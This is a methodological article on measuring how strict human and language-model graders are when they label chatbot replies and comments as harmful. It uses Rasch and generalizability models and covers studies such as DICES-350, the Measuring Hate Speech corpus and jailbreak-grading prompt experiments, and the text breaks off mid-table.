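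Some methods avoid infinite estimates by assuming that harm follows a particular distribution, usually a bell curve. A bell curve suits a benchmark poorly if most replies are plain refusals and a few are detailed instructions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) instead estimates the shape of the distribution from the data. A reply with unanimous grades then gets a finite value, though this value comes largely from the other replies.

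### Linking the graders

The comparison of A and B worked because both graded the same replies. If A grades only the replies of one tested model and B only those of another, no calculation can show whether A is stricter or the model it graded is more harmful. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains that the software then reports one of infinitely many equally good solutions. A researcher can add the same number of logits, whatever it is, to every value in one group without changing the fit.

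Graders don't all have to grade every reply, as long as a chain of shared replies connects them. In the Council of Europe chapter's data, 18 raters marked essays in pairs, and one of them also marked two of the essays marked by each of the other 17. Without that rater's extra work, the panel would have split into three groups with no common scale. For harm grading, the simplest link is a set of replies that every grader and every human rater labels.

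Language models can grade a whole benchmark cheaply, so links are most likely to be missing between studies done at different times. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models marked essays in Portuguese and English, but the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 between the two rounds, so it has no English marks. A benchmark team can link an old grader to a later study only if that grader labels the shared replies before it is withdrawn.

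Format also has a linking problem. Winsteps gives the example of a model with one term for a student called John and another for being male. Because John is always male, the model cannot divide his results between the two terms. Similarly, if a reply exists only as a story, the model cannot separate *H* from *F*. One remedy, *group anchoring*, is to assume that the stories and the lists are equally harmful on average. This is reasonable if a researcher assigned formats to contents at random, but not if the tested models determined them. A better solution is to restyle replies so that the same content appears as both a list and a story. Both versions then have the same *H*, so any consistent difference between their ratings belongs to *F*.

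### Leniency that every grader shares

Even with perfect links, the scale has no natural zero. Adding one logit to every reply's harm and every grader's severity leaves *H* − *S* unchanged, so the predicted verdicts stay the same. Researchers usually set the average severity to zero, which makes the panel's average grader neutral by definition. If all the graders are one logit too lenient, every reply's estimated harm is one logit too low, and no fit statistic shows the error.

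In Sunkavalli's results, whether a grader looks harsh or generous can depend on the choice of zero. Essay marks run from bad to good, so a high severity parameter means a harsh marker. Measured against human marks on a scale of 0 to 1,000, 11 of the 12 language models were harsh, and the whole panel was harsh by an average of 88 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 56 points below the human marks, but would have looked 32 points generous if the zero had been the panel average. The choice of zero didn't affect the order of the graders or the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most generous.

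Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to eight human raters and another to their 17 language models. They set the average severity to zero in each, so the two sets of estimates cannot be used to tell whether the language models were harsher than the people. All 25 raters rated the same summaries, so fitting a single Rasch model to all of them would allow that comparison.

A researcher needs outside information to detect leniency that the whole panel shares. *Anchoring* means fixing some values in advance and estimating the rest around them. A team could have trusted people rate a set of replies, fix each reply's harm at the value from those ratings, and then estimate the graders' severity parameters. A parameter of 0.4 would then mean that a grader is 0.4 logits more lenient than those people, rather than the other graders. The default recommended minimums in the R function *audit_mfrm_anchors*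 are five common anchors and 30 ratings for each grader or other element. Five replies are too few if they all involve the same kind of harm, since a grader could match people on weapons and differ from them on fraud.

Anchors also pass on the errors of whoever set them. Sunkavalli's human marks came from practice websites that didn't record who had marked which essay, so Sunkavalli used them only to set the scale's zero point and did not treat the human markers as a rater whose quality could be judged.

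Restyled replies can stand in for human ratings when checking for a format bias that all graders share. If all graders are 0.6 logits too lenient toward stories, every story's harm estimate is 0.6 logits too low, and ordinary replies don't reveal the error. With matched versions of the same content, the 0.6 appears in *F*, provided the rewriting didn't change the harm. But matched versions can't reveal leniency that applies equally to all formats.

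### Testing one grader against one format

Differences *between* graders in how they treat a format are easier to estimate and don't require restyled replies. Suppose A alone flags 30 lists and B alone flags 10, a difference of 1.1 logits. Among the stories, A alone flags 30 and B alone flags 3, a difference of 2.3 logits. The harm of the replies cancels out again, so relative to A, B is 1.2 logits more lenient on stories than on lists.

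The result is still relative, since A could be the unusual one. The *SF* terms have the same limitation, because researchers usually define them to average zero across graders. The stories in an ordinary benchmark may also cover different subjects from the lists, in which case B may be lenient toward the subject rather than the format. Restyled replies rule this out because they change the format and keep the subject the same.

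In the standard test, the researcher first estimates all the other terms and holds them at those values, then estimates *SF* for each combination and divides it by its standard error to get a *t* value. Values above 2 or below −2 deserve a closer look. In the Council of Europe chapter, the *t* values for essays by women and men were all between −0.81 and 0.91, so this test gave no sign that any rater treated the two groups differently. The raters were less consistent across the three marking criteria. Ten of the 54 combinations of rater and criterion had *t* values of at least 2 in either direction, when chance would produce two or three. A study with twelve graders and four formats would involve 48 tests, so the researcher should also expect about two false alarms and adjust for them.

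It was harder to decide whether the whole panel treated women and men differently. Women's essays scored 0.66 logits higher, and the chapter's reason for treating the gap as real is that a meta-analysis of 165 earlier studies had found a small female advantage in verbal tests. Nobody has a comparable expectation for how harmful stories are relative to lists, so interpreting a panel-wide gap between formats requires restyled replies or human labels.

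Winsteps' *Extended Rater Representations (Elliott & Buttery, 2022)* describes two ways the Facets software can handle an interaction that a researcher has found. It can report the interaction and leave all other estimates unchanged, which is enough for a warning about a grader. Or it can include the interaction in the model, which also changes the harm estimates. Only the second option keeps B's leniency toward stories from lowering the estimated harm of the stories B graded.

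### Fit statistics

A researcher can use the fitted model's predictions to find graders whose verdicts are more surprising than they should be. For a yes-or-no verdict, let *x* be 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", and let *P* be the predicted probability of "unsafe". The squared surprise is (*x* − *P*)² / (*P*(1 − *P*)). *Outfit* is the average squared surprise over all of a grader's verdicts. *Infit* is the sum of (*x* − *P*)² divided by the sum of *P*(1 − *P*), which gives more weight to borderline replies. Both should be close to 1.

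If a grader flags a reply that had a 2% chance of being flagged, the squared surprise is 49. Over 100 verdicts, this raises outfit by 0.49, enough to push a normal grader to the edge of the usual limits. If the *P*(1 − *P*) values add up to 10, it raises infit by only about 0.1. When harm is rare, a high outfit may therefore reflect one odd verdict, so infit is a better measure of whether a grader is generally erratic.

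Linacre's limits for both statistics are 0.5 and 1.5, and other researchers prefer a narrower range, such as 0.7 to 1.3. A high value means the grader's verdicts are more random than the model predicts. A low value means they are too predictable, which can result from avoiding the ends of the scale or a halo effect. In human panels, a low value can also mean that two raters have been consulting each other.

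Good fit is weak evidence of accuracy, because the Rasch model's predictions come from the panel's own ratings. In Cong and colleagues' study, the model fitted both the human ratings and the language models' ratings well by these standards, but the two sets of quality estimates for the 1,600 summaries had a correlation of only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven larger language models.

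### Repeated calls to the same model

The many-facet model assumes that the verdicts are independent given the terms in the equation. Repeated calls to one grader break this assumption, because a grader that misunderstands a reply once will probably misunderstand it again.

Suppose a grader labels 100 borderline replies whose harm is already known. The standard error of its severity parameter is about 0.2 logits. If a researcher runs the grader ten times on each reply and enters all 1,000 verdicts, the software reports a standard error of 0.06, even if the extra 900 verdicts are exact copies of the first 100.

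In Sunkavalli's data, random variation between repeated calls had a variance of 1,877 squared points, and the interaction between grader and essay had a variance of 3,471. Averaging repeated calls reduces only the first, so about two thirds of the combined variance would remain even after many calls. If a many-facet model counted every call as new evidence, however, its reported error would shrink toward zero as calls were added.

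The many-facet model has the same difficulty when different raters judge the same piece of work. An abstract from the University of Washington compares it with the *hierarchical rater model*, which first estimates an ideal rating for each piece of work and then models how each rater departs from it. According to the abstract, the hierarchical model gives a more realistic picture of the uncertainty. Mignemi and colleagues instead add a term for each combination of rater and person rated. In harm grading, this term would represent one grader's persistent view of one reply, and repeated calls would help to estimate it without counting as new evidence about the reply's harm. A researcher without software for these models can enter a single verdict per grader and reply, and use the repeats only to check consistency. Graders from the same model family may need similar treatment, because Anand found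 closer agreement among them.

### When graders differ in more than strictness

In the equation so far, all graders respond equally sharply to differences in harm. They may not. Some models give each grader a slope, called its *discrimination*, that multiplies *H* − *S*. Here are two graders with the same severity parameter of 0.4 but different slopes:

| Content's harm (logits) | Flagged by a grader with slope 0.5 | Flagged by a grader with slope 2 |
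|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 73% | 98% |

The grader with the shallow slope flags far more harmless replies than the other grader does, and fewer harmful ones. An ordinary Rasch model would therefore estimate it to be strict on a benchmark full of refusals and lenient on a red-teaming set, and neither estimate would be useful for the other dataset.

Sunkavalli found signs of this in essay marking. On average, the language models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because the essays with the highest human marks include some that the humans overrated. A check on English essays with two human raters avoided the artifact, and the pattern remained in two of the four sets, was absent in one, and was reversed in the other. Differences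 in slope are therefore plausible for harm graders too, but they have to be measured for each grader and benchmark.

Researchers disagree about what to do when slopes differ. In the Rasch tradition, the model defines good measurement, and data that don't fit it give "a distorted picture of the latent variable" (Winsteps), meaning the quantity to be measured. Rasch researchers therefore look for the cause of the misfit and fix or remove it, which for a harm grader might mean rewording the prompt or dropping the grader. They argue that a severity parameter has a clear meaning only when slopes are equal, because otherwise grader B is more lenient than grader A on some replies but not on others.

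Researchers in *item response theory*, the wider family of models, prefer to change the model to suit the data. Mignemi and colleagues consider equal consistency among raters an unrealistic assumption in many settings, and their model has slopes for both raters and items. With a handful of graders and few harmful replies, estimates of these slopes are imprecise. Unrestricted slopes could also let one rater contribute 100 times as much information as another, which is why *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) caps a rater's slope at 1.

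The Rasch position makes most sense for a team that is still choosing its graders and can discard one that fits badly. Someone analyzing published verdicts cannot choose the graders, and dropping a misfitting one would only hide its effect on the published rates. To check whether slopes matter, the analyst can use human ratings to split the replies into a less harmful half and a more harmful half, then estimate the severity parameters separately for each. If the graders' relative positions differ between the halves by more than their standard errors can explain, the model needs slopes.

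### Comparison with generalizability theory

Sunkavalli applied both methods to the same Portuguese essays. In the generalizability analysis, differences in the graders' overall severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in marks, which a D study could use to compare panel sizes. The Rasch analysis estimated severity at −0.38 logits for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adjusting marks from Sonnet 4.6 alone requires its own severity estimate, which the 16.7% doesn't provide. Niu, Bradley and colleagues likewise point out in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that generalizability coefficients can't adjust scores for rater effects, but that a many-facet model can if it fits well and the raters are linked. They use AI safety ratings as their example.

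The choice depends partly on how an organization uses its raters. According to Winsteps, essay-scoring programs want interchangeable raters and use generalizability theory to check that the random variation is small. Most serious users of the Facets software were in medicine, where examiners act as independent experts and each candidate's pass or fail matters. A benchmark that averages over a rotating panel of graders is more like essay scoring, while a company that publishes an attack success rate from one grader is more like a medical exam, because that grader's leniency affects the whole result.

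Generalizability theory gives disagreement about individual replies its own component, content × grader, whereas the basic Rasch model has no term for it and shows it only as misfit. In Sunkavalli's data this component was 14.3% of the variance, almost as large as the 16.7% for overall severity. Subtracting each grader's severity would remove the 16.7% but not the 14.3%. A corrected harm rate for a whole benchmark could therefore be much more accurate than the raw one, even though many verdicts on single replies would still be wrong.

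## Rasch analyses of people and language models rating harmful text

Researchers have fitted Rasch models to two large public sets of ratings of harmful text. In DICES-350, people judged a chatbot's replies. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, people rated social media comments, and nine language models later rated some of the same comments. Researchers can use both sets to measure how much raters differ in strictness, but not how response format affects ratings, because each reply and comment exists only in its original form.

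### People judging chatbot replies

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke an early Google chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last turn. In total, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations on 16 criteria, answering no, yes or unsure. The team then removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 raters and 36,400 overall verdicts.

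In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), a single "yes" on any criterion makes the overall verdict "unsafe". The criteria cover political statements and product endorsements as well as hate and dangerous content, so a rater can look strict about harm when they mainly object to chatbots talking about politics. Unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was one of the warning signs that led to a manual check and possible removal. This catches careless raters but may also catch careful ones with unusual standards, in which case the remaining 104 raters differ less in strictness than the people first recruited.

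In one conversation, a person proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they get back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Seventy percent of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

A many-facet analysis of DICES-350 compared three groups of raters:

| Group | Raters | Verdicts of "unsafe" |
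|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 39.1% |
| Black, Latine and multiracial | 58 | 33.9% |
| White | 25 | 28.7% |

Asian raters were the strictest on average and White raters the most lenient. The analysis calls these figures detection rates, but it didn't compare the verdicts with the expert safety labels that exist for all 350 conversations, so a higher rate could mean more harm found or more false alarms.

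The analysis uses a logistic mixed model, which resembles a yes-or-no Rasch model but assumes that the rater terms are normally distributed. It also has terms for race, gender and topic, and for interactions of topic with race and gender. A positive coefficient indicates strictness, so its sign is the opposite of a severity parameter's on a harm scale.

White raters were 1.05 logits more lenient than Asian raters (p = 0.025). The pooled group was 0.73 logits more lenient than Asian raters, but the p-value of 0.059 was just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In a model with race × topic terms, such coefficients normally describe only the baseline topic, which was gender and sexuality. The gap between White and Asian raters shrinks to 0.37 logits for health conversations, and the gap between the pooled group and Asian raters shrinks to 0.26 logits for political ones.

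These topic differences are uncertain. The p-values for health and politics are 0.076 and 0.062. A third interaction, for miscellaneous conversations, has a p-value of 0.013, but the model has 12 race × topic terms, and chance would produce at least one value that small about 15% of the time. The researchers also chose the three racial groups after an initial look at the data, which tends to make p-values too small.

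The large number of verdicts does little to reduce this uncertainty. If most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of raters in each group, the published standard errors imply that strictness varied within a group with a standard deviation of about 1.5 logits, which is more than the gap between the groups. Even on the baseline topic, a randomly chosen White rater would be stricter than a randomly chosen Asian rater about 30% of the time, so race would be a poor guide to how strict any one person is.

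The model also seems to have used fewer verdicts than the 36,400 in the dataset. Its AIC and BIC, two measures of fit, are 216.3 apart. They differ only in the penalty for each parameter, which is 2 for AIC and the natural logarithm of the sample size for BIC. With 30 parameters, that gap gives a sample size of about 10,000.

Homan and colleagues, who include several of the dataset's creators, reached a different conclusion about race. They fitted Bayesian multilevel models to a larger collection of 101,286 verdicts from 252 raters in the United States and India, including the DICES-350 verdicts. Race alone made no clear difference once they held the other characteristics constant, but combinations of race and gender did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to give an answer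 other than "safe", so grouping all Asian raters together could hide both patterns.

The two analyses also differ on age, which had no significant effect in the first and a strong one in the second. The direction of that effect is unclear, because Homan and colleagues report fewer "safe" verdicts from older raters in the text of their paper but fewer "unsafe" ones in a figure caption. The DICES ratings are good evidence that people differ widely in strictness, but they don't support a fixed correction for each demographic group.

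### How many raters a team needs

In the many-facet analysis, researchers also simulated teams of three to ten raters, and they recommended diverse teams of eight to ten. Average reliability rose from 62.2% for teams of three to 70.3% for teams of ten, and two of the 12 team designs reached the researchers' target of 70%.

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The researchers describe them as pairwise reliability, but average agreement between pairs of raters shouldn't rise with team size, because a larger team only has more pairs of the same kind. If the figures describe the reliability of a team's average score, 0.62 for three raters should rise to about 0.85 for ten.

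The evidence that diversity improves reliability is also weak. The two had a correlation of 0.58 across the simulated teams, but larger teams were also more diverse. Among teams of eight, a balanced team reached 70.1%, compared with an average of 69.0%. A diverse team may still be worth having because it represents more of the people who use a chatbot.

### A middle answer that raters hardly use

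Niu and colleagues, from the same research group, fitted a many-facet model with thresholds to a small part of DICES-350. They used five randomly chosen raters, 100 conversations and six summary ratings for each. The severity parameters ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. R5, the rater at 1.66, found almost no harm and is therefore the most lenient of the five, although Niu and colleagues call R5 the most severe. R4, at −0.83, is the strictest. On a yes-or-no question where R5 had an even chance of saying yes, R4 would say yes 92% of the time.

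All five raters had infit values close to 1, and Niu and colleagues conclude that each applied a consistent standard of their own. The correlation between each rater and the other four was only 0.34 to 0.51, so the raters differed not only in strictness but also in which conversations they considered harmful.

"Unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm. Niu and colleagues suggest dropping it or defining it better. Raters may have used it to express doubt about their own judgment rather than a level of harm between "no" and "yes". Homan and colleagues treated it as a middle level, with safe as 0, unsure as 1 and unsafe as 2. A grading prompt that offers a language model an "unclear" option has the same problem if the software counts that answer as half harmful.

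The result comes from only five people. The analysis also counts some information twice, because one of the six ratings is the overall verdict, which follows automatically from a rater's other answers. This makes the severity estimates look more precise than they are.

### A hate speech scale built from human ratings

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has many more raters, each of whom saw few texts. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, and in 2019 paid 11,143 American crowd workers to rate them. Workers answered ten questions about each comment they rated, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanization, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended a group, and whether it was hate speech.

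A many-facet Rasch model combined the answers into one score for each comment. The scale runs from supportive messages through neutral remarks and insults to calls for genocide. In one sample from the corpus described in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), the scores ranged from −8.21 to 6.30 logits, with a standard deviation of 2.31.

Most workers never saw the same comments, so the researchers had to assign comments in a way that linked the workers. Each worker rated a batch of 26 comments, six of which came from a shared reference set. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went into four different batches. This connected all the workers and gave each of them both mild and extreme comments. Reliability was 94% for both the comment scores and the workers' severity parameters.

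### Nine language models on the human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used this scale to measure language models. They gave nine models the same ten questions about 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings. They anchored the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the human values and estimated each model's severity parameter. A negative parameter means the model is strict.

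| Language model | Severity parameter | Odds of a more hateful answer, relative to a rater at zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.3 times |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.5 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.6 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.0 times |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.1 times |
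| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.6 times |

All nine models were stricter than the median human rater. GPT-5.4 was only slightly stricter. Where a rater with zero severity has an even chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers, GPT-5.4 chooses it about 54% of the time and Llama 3.3 chooses it 78% of the time. Llama's shift is a little over half the standard deviation of the comment scores, which is enough to change many borderline verdicts but not enough for a neutral comment to be rated like a call for violence.

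The language models are strict relative to American crowd workers in 2019, so their ratings aren't necessarily wrong. Someone who thinks those workers overlooked too much abuse might prefer the language models' standard.

Sachdeva and Boudol then tested 33 models on the 70 comments and compared their severity parameters with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. The correlation was 0.52, with more capable models tending to be more lenient and closer to the human raters. Capability accounts for only about 27% of the variation in severity, and models from the same company sometimes differed a lot. They suggest several possible reasons for the correlation, including changes in training over time, more use of reasoning, and better judgment. The correlation isn't enough to tell which of these is right, and it is a weak basis for predicting how strict a new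 model will be.

These results are about comments written by people. The questions ask how a comment treats a group, while graders of jailbreak replies often have to decide whether a text gives usable help with a crime. A model could be strict about insults but lenient about instructions for fraud, and a severity parameter from the hate speech scale would not show this.

### Strictness depends on the question

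A single severity parameter also doesn't fully describe a model's ratings within hate speech. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models were stricter than their overall parameters predicted when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, and they were generally more lenient than predicted on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

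Two comments illustrate the difference. One used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people said it was dehumanizing, but only two of the nine language models did. The other described violence against disabled people. About 88% of people and a similar share of models said it was violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models. The authors think the models read the severe questions more literally than people did. They also think the models tend to call a comment hate speech whenever negative language appears near the name of a group, possibly because of safety training.

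The same model may look strict when a grading prompt asks only "Is this hateful?" and lenient when the rubric asks about specific kinds of harm. A severity parameter averaged over the two prompts would not describe how the model grades under either one.

Question order also affected the ratings. The original prompt ran from sentiment up to genocide, then asked about attacking or defending a group and about hate speech. A second version reversed the first eight questions and left the last two in place. Most models became more lenient when the severe questions came first, and the change was significant for the four least capable models by the index: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3. Their odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 (MiniMax) and 1.84 (GPT-OSS). A factor of 1.84 lowers a 50% chance to 35%.

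The change for GPT-OSS is 0.61 logits, which would move its severity parameter from −0.76 to about −0.15, close to that of GPT-5.4 under the original order. Changing the prompt can therefore shift a model's severity by as much as the difference between one of the strictest models in the table and the most lenient. The order may not account for the whole shift, because the reversed prompt also left out an example in the question on dehumanization.

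Asking each question in a separate prompt changed one model even more. MiniMax became much stricter, moving from −0.40 to −1.03 logits. GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-OSS all shifted by less than 0.2 logits. A severity parameter thus applies only to a particular model and prompt, and a team that changes the prompt should estimate it again.

### Strictness toward comments about different groups

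Raters can also be stricter about hostility toward some groups than toward others. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) used Rasch models to estimate how readily each human participant saw hate speech against each of eight social groups. A higher estimate means a stricter rater, which is the reverse of the severity parameter in the hate speech corpus.

Sachdeva and Boudol studied the question in language models with 5,990 comments that targeted 14 groups. The effect was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models were stricter about comments targeting Muslims than their overall parameters predicted, and most were stricter about comments targeting Jewish people. They were generally more lenient about comments targeting gay people. The more capable models were generally more lenient than predicted about comments targeting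 Black people, and the less capable ones were generally stricter.

With this many comments, even a small effect can be statistically significant, so the count of 82 is weak evidence of how large the differences are. The differences also may not be bias in the language models, because each effect is measured against human scores. If the crowd workers underrated hostility toward Muslims, a fair model would look too strict about it. The analysis shows that people and models rate these comments differently, but deciding which of them is biased would require other evidence.

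### High agreement and disordered thresholds

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted a Rasch model to the language models' ratings alone. It ranked the 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the thresholds for dehumanization, violence and genocide were badly disordered, so the five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" did not work as five rising levels.

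The usual agreement statistics did not reveal this. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.76 among the language models on the violence question. Raters can agree closely while all skipping the same middle answers. People also had trouble with these questions, and the human scale that Sachdeva and Boudol used reduces all three to two answers each. A harm rubric with five levels may need the same treatment, and its developers can check the thresholds in a pilot study to find out.

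The language models agreed with each other more than people did on nine of the ten questions. On the direct question about hate speech, agreement among the models was 0.86, one of the highest levels, but their agreement with the median human answer was the lowest of any question, at 0.70 on a related statistic. The models shared a stricter standard on this question, so adding more of them to a panel would not have brought its verdicts closer to the human ones.

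Sachdeva and Boudol had each model rate each comment only once, so they couldn't measure how much a model's answers vary between runs. In the main analysis, each model also answered all ten questions in a single reply. Its answers probably influenced each other, which would make the reported standard errors too small.

### Replacing a human rater with a language model

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tested newer language models on both datasets without using a Rasch model. Their test draws three human ratings for each text, replaces one with a language model's rating, and measures how much disagreement grows. By default, a model passes if there is evidence that the increase is less than 10%.

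On DICES-350, four models passed with the best of several prompts: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and open-weight Gemma 3 12B. This is a modest achievement, because the people hardly agreed with each other. Their alpha was only 0.20, and a model could pass while lowering it by almost 0.08, to just above 0.12. Choosing the best prompt after seeing the results also makes passing easier.

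Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within 13 groups of raters, divided by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three models failed among Latine raters, who Aroyo and colleagues had found agreed with each other more than other groups did. A language model that doesn't follow a group's shared standard lowers agreement more when that standard is clearer.

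None of the models passed the test on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Their strictness may be part of the reason, but the test can't separate it from other kinds of disagreement. A model that ranked every comment as people do, but was one logit stricter, could fail. A Rasch analysis would show that its ratings are still useful once corrected for the constant difference.

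## Studies that vary the grader and the grading prompt

A constant correction for strictness works only if the grader stays equally strict when someone rewords its instructions, updates the model or runs it again. Several studies from 2026 tested this by giving the same material to different graders or using different grading prompts. Only some graded model replies for harm. The others graded essays, summaries or records of an AI agent's actions, but some of these have more complete designs.

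### Error in a safety benchmark's average

Messing sent 36 of AILuminate's demonstration requests to Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Three graders labeled the 141 usable replies safe or unsafe under five wordings of the grading prompt, with eight repeats. The first column of figures below comes from Messing. The second is calculated from the first for a benchmark with one grader and one prompt, leaving out the smallest components.

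| Source of variance in the benchmark's average | 3 graders, 5 prompts | 1 grader, 1 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 43.8% | 34% |
| Replies within a hazard category | 20.8% | 5% |
| Reply × grader | 16.7% | 13% |
| Prompt × grader | 12.4% | 48% |
| Prompt wording alone | under 0.5% | under 1% |

These are shares of the variance of the benchmark's *average*, not of a single verdict. Averaging over 141 replies divides the reply × grader component by 141, because disagreements about particular replies mostly cancel out. It doesn't reduce the grader component, since a strict grader is strict throughout. Multiplying the reply × grader component by 141 again shows that in a single verdict it is about 54 times as large as the grader component, and that the grader's overall strictness explains at most 1.3% of the variance. Disagreement over particular replies is therefore a bigger concern than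 overall strictness when judging whether one reply is harmful, but the reverse is true for a published harm rate.

The figure of under 0.5% for prompt wording means that no wording made all three graders much stricter or more lenient. A wording could still make one grader stricter and another more lenient, which is the prompt × grader interaction. This interaction's share is only 12.4% in the full design because Messing averaged over 15 combinations of grader and prompt, but it becomes the largest source of error when only one combination is used.

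Three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. The same arithmetic suggests that three graders with one prompt would cut it by about 39% at triple the cost, and one grader with three prompts by about 18%. Grading ten times as many replies with the same grader and prompt would cut it by only 9%. Messing's full design costs 120 times as much as the basic one but improves on the design with three graders and three prompts by only 5%. Rotating the three graders, as Zhu and colleagues propose, would cut the error by about a third without extra calls.

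Messing used a small panel of three graders and dropped each in turn. The three components that involve the grader still made up 68% to 83% of the variance, against 73% for the full panel. No single grader is therefore responsible for the result, but a different panel could give quite different shares. The result is also limited by the 94% safe rate. Messing describes the borderline cases as disagreements about whether a refusal was adequate, so the graders' strictness could be different for responses that give detailed instructions for a crime. The statistical model has no term for grader × tested model, so it can't show whether a grader favors one of the four tested models.

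### Twelve wordings for one grader

Zhang found much larger effects of wording. Six of the 12 grading prompts told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to split the reply into claims and check each one, and the other six asked for a single overall judgment. Half of each group also gave the grader an expert persona, making four types of prompt with three wordings each.

| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest gap between wordings of one type |
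|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The features that Zhang deliberately varied had little effect. The average harmful rate was 10.7% with prompts that asked for claim-by-claim checks and 13.6% with prompts that asked for an overall judgment, and the persona changed the rate by 1.5 points. Surface wording mattered more. One system prompt began "Evaluate AI model responses" and asked for "claim-level decomposition", and another told the grader to "decompose and evaluate" responses "at the claim level". DeepSeek's harmful rate was 21.1% with the first prompt and 35.1% with the second. It's hard to see how a benchmark designer could have predicted which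 prompt would lead to stricter grading.

Most of the effect may come from copyright. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate ranged from about 6% to 18%. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their rate changed by 39.6 points, enough to explain about 10 of those 12 points. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't change at all. The prompts share a definition of harm based on actionable information, which gives little basis for deciding whether a paraphrased song lyric counts. The 10-point estimate is rough because Zhang's category figures imply an overall harmful rate of about 9%, while the main results average 12%.

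DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all 12 prompts, but the order in the middle was less stable. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%). A benchmark can therefore identify a clear outlier with almost any of these prompts but can't reliably rank models with similar rates.

Zhang and Messing disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Zhang's main experiment uses only Sonnet as a grader, so its wording effect combines the effect all graders would share with Sonnet's own reaction. In Messing's data, wording matters because of such grader-specific reactions. Zhang also reports the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 results, which is always larger than a typical difference. For DeepSeek, that gap is 24 points, while the standard deviation across prompts is about 9. The datasets also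 differ, since AILuminate's replies were nearly all clearly safe, while HarmBench has many requests whose replies a reasonable grader could label either way. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody knows whether 13% or 37% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran five published grading procedures on the same Qwen model and compared their verdicts with human labels. In one set of 330 replies, people had labeled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's accuracy figures imply 48 mistakes for JailbreakBench's procedure, which asks for one overall verdict, and 16 for JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. Switching from JailbreakBench's procedure to JADES would therefore change many individual verdicts but lower the attack success rate only from 26% to 23%, because most of JailbreakBench's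 mistakes canceled out.

### Rewriting the safety policy

Zhang's prompts were meant to be equivalent, but nobody checked. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had three people compare each rewritten safety policy with the original on six points, including scope, exceptions and how much risk it allowed. The rewrites changed sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. LLM graders then used the policies to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe.

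Verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same, so Weng and colleagues ran the original prompt three times to measure this background rate and subtracted it from their results. As a comparison, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which *should* change verdicts.

| Grader | Changed on a plain rerun | Extra changes from equivalent rewrites | Changed when the policy became lenient |
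|---|---|---|---|
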